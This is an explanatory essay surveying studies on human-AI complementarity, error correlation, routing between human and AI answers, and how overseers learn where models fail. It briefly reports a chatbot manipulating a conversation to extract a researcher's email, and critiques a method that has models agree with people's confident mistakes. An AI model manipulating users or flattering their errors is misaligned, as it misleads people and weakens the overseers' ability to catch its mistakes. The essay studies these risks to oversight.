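Human-AI complementarity usually means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, set a stricter test: a person paired with a model must do better than both a pair of people and a pair of models. They had 145 people and five image classifiers sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers then used a statistical method to combine each pair's answers and confidence scores.

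The scores of a person and a model had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two models. Mixed pairs were often the most accurate, even when the model was somewhat worse than the person or somewhat better. In a slightly rearranged form, the strength of a mixed pair's combined evidence is

$$r_{HM} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

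where *a*_H and *a*_M measure how strongly the person's and the model's scores favour the correct label, σ is the spread of the scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. A higher *r* means a more accurate pair.

Steyvers and colleagues illustrate this formula with correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two models. With those values, the mixed pair beats both two people and two models if the model's evidence is between about 79% and 139% as strong as the person's. If the model became more human-like and its correlation with the person rose to 0.62, as between two people, the range would shrink to between 100% and 106%, leaving aside very unequal pairs. A model of similar ability would then still help about as much as a second person, but the pair would lose most of the benefit of combining a person with something different.

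Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible, and note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate human vision. Their result applies most directly when someone combines the human and AI judgments on every case, as in the last row of the table.

People may also combine the judgments badly. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a worker who doesn't realise that the AI relies on some of the same evidence, and so counts it twice. Suppose the worker is right 80% of the time alone and gives full weight to an AI that is right 67% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the worker's accuracy would rise to 83% if the two had no evidence in common, but fall to 79% if the worker already knew 90% of the AI's evidence. The drop is small, but the worker might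 also feel surer of the answer because the AI seems to confirm it.

Developers can't easily make a model's errors more independent of human errors after training it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compared forecasting errors by people and language models and found a positive correlation. The researchers tried prompts that asked the models to correct for human errors, argue against the obvious view or use different information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

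### Do real teams benefit?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The table gives the difference between the combination and the better of the two in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

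| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than the person | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both bird pictures and hotel reviews. On the bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

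This weakens the case for relying on independent checks, because a person who is less accurate than the model may override its correct answers as well as its mistakes. The experiments also predate today's models, which outperform people at more tasks. However, the analysis measured overall accuracy and did not compare human-like errors with other kinds. In some jobs, catching a dangerous error may also justify more false alarms.

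Shi and colleagues' results show how hard it is to benefit from independent errors without foresight. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and people were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to use would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tested routers, which are programs that choose between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing confidence. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the router that performed best on the test for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or AI alone, whichever was better.

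The people had the right answers, but the routers failed to identify when to use them. A human-like model would make fewer errors that people could correct, though an overseer might know better where to look for them.

Showing people the model's suggestions also made them less independent. Without suggestions, raters were right on 36.7% of the cases Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% when they saw three possible answers from Sonnet. Raters were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, so other differences may have contributed. But the drop was large, and it occurred even though the suggestions were in random order and had no confidence scores.

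Some corrections follow patterns. In a security task in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people noticed manipulation that the AI missed, such as a chatbot steering a conversation to get a researcher's email address. The AI detected technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links disguised as educational resources. An overseer could use such a pattern to divide the work. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a router based on each question's content identified more of the useful human corrections than one based on how consistently the model answered, but it also replaced more of the model's correct answers.

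### Agreement and trust

Human-like answers may also make people more willing to listen to a model. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people follow their own judgment when they feel sure, and that when they feel unsure, they are more likely to take the model's advice the more often it has agreed with them when they felt sure. Under this assumption, if a model contradicts someone on 20% of the cases they feel sure about, they follow its advice on only 80% of the rest. A model that corrects people's confident mistakes could therefore lose influence when they are unsure and need its help.

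Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one model can't be best at both agreeing with people and helping them. They propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people on cases where people feel sure and the other trained to be accurate on cases where they don't. In tests using recorded human answers and confidence ratings, this made teams up to 9% more accurate than a standard model did. The tests relied on assumptions about how people respond to advice, so they don't show that real people would benefit as much.

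The method is also risky for oversight. People who feel sure of a wrong answer might check it again if the model disagrees, but the method assumes they never change their minds. It therefore treats a model that agrees with their confident mistakes as doing no extra harm.

### Errors that people can learn

Suppose 60 of the invented model's 100 errors fall in 200 cases that match a documented rule, like the heron photographs with date stamps, and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors in the cases they check. Checking those 200 cases would catch 54 errors, and checking everything would catch 90. These results match or beat those of both original models, no matter how many cases the reviewer checks.

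Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, tested how well people learn such rules. In their terms, an AI model's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A person's mental model of that boundary is their idea of when to trust the AI.

In the experiment, objects passed along a virtual assembly line, and an AI called Marvin classified each as defective or not. Workers could accept its answer or press a button to get the correct one. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

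The rules that determined Marvin's errors were arbitrary. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule rather than two, and less when the objects had more features to track.

Workers' choices also improved more when Marvin's errors were consistent. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that matched the rule and never on others, workers' choices improved with practice. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, only about half of the workers made the best choice, and practice hardly helped. This may be because accepting Marvin's answer on those other objects earned only 1 cent on average, and the occasional 16-cent losses made accepting look like a mistake. Language-model errors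 that vary from run to run could be hard to learn for the same reason.

The experiment favoured learning. The button always gave the correct answer, so workers who foresaw an error could always avoid it. Few real overseers have such a reliable alternative. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers.

People who learn when an AI fails can sometimes prevent the error. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers deliberately gave AI players strange weaknesses. One stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the AI had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could move their own units to draw the enemies elsewhere, so that the AI kept attacking. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one.

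*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* notes that people rely on calculators without hesitation, though a calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's. In its experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, not a significant difference. So people did not clearly avoid a tool with strange errors, at least when the pattern was easy to see. The bids measured willingness to rely on the tool, not ability to predict its mistakes.

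The rules overseers learn about a model's failures can also become outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines how to update a model without invalidating what its users have learned about it. Bansal and colleagues describe related work in which a more accurate update made the team perform worse because the new model failed on cases where users had learned to trust it. Adversarial training could cause the same problem. An overseer used to an ordinary ResNet-50 would be badly misled about low-contrast pictures after switching to the robust version, which gets most of them wrong.

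When developers update a model, they can take the cases the old version got right and measure what share the new version still gets right. They can also penalise new errors on those cases during training, which would help preserve an overseer's knowledge of where the model is reliable, whether or not its errors are human-like.

There is little direct evidence on which kind of error is best for oversight. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that few studies have compared error patterns. A useful experiment would give reviewers three equally accurate models, one with human-like errors, one with documented errors and one with scattered errors, and vary how many outputs the reviewers could check.

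Documented errors also have a practical disadvantage, because someone has to discover the pattern before users can learn it. Cabrera and colleagues propose that developers find these patterns through testing and then tell users how the AI performs on different groups of cases. But testing can miss important weaknesses, as it did with KataGo. Human-like errors are therefore most useful when a model is new or changes often, before anyone has listed its weaknesses.
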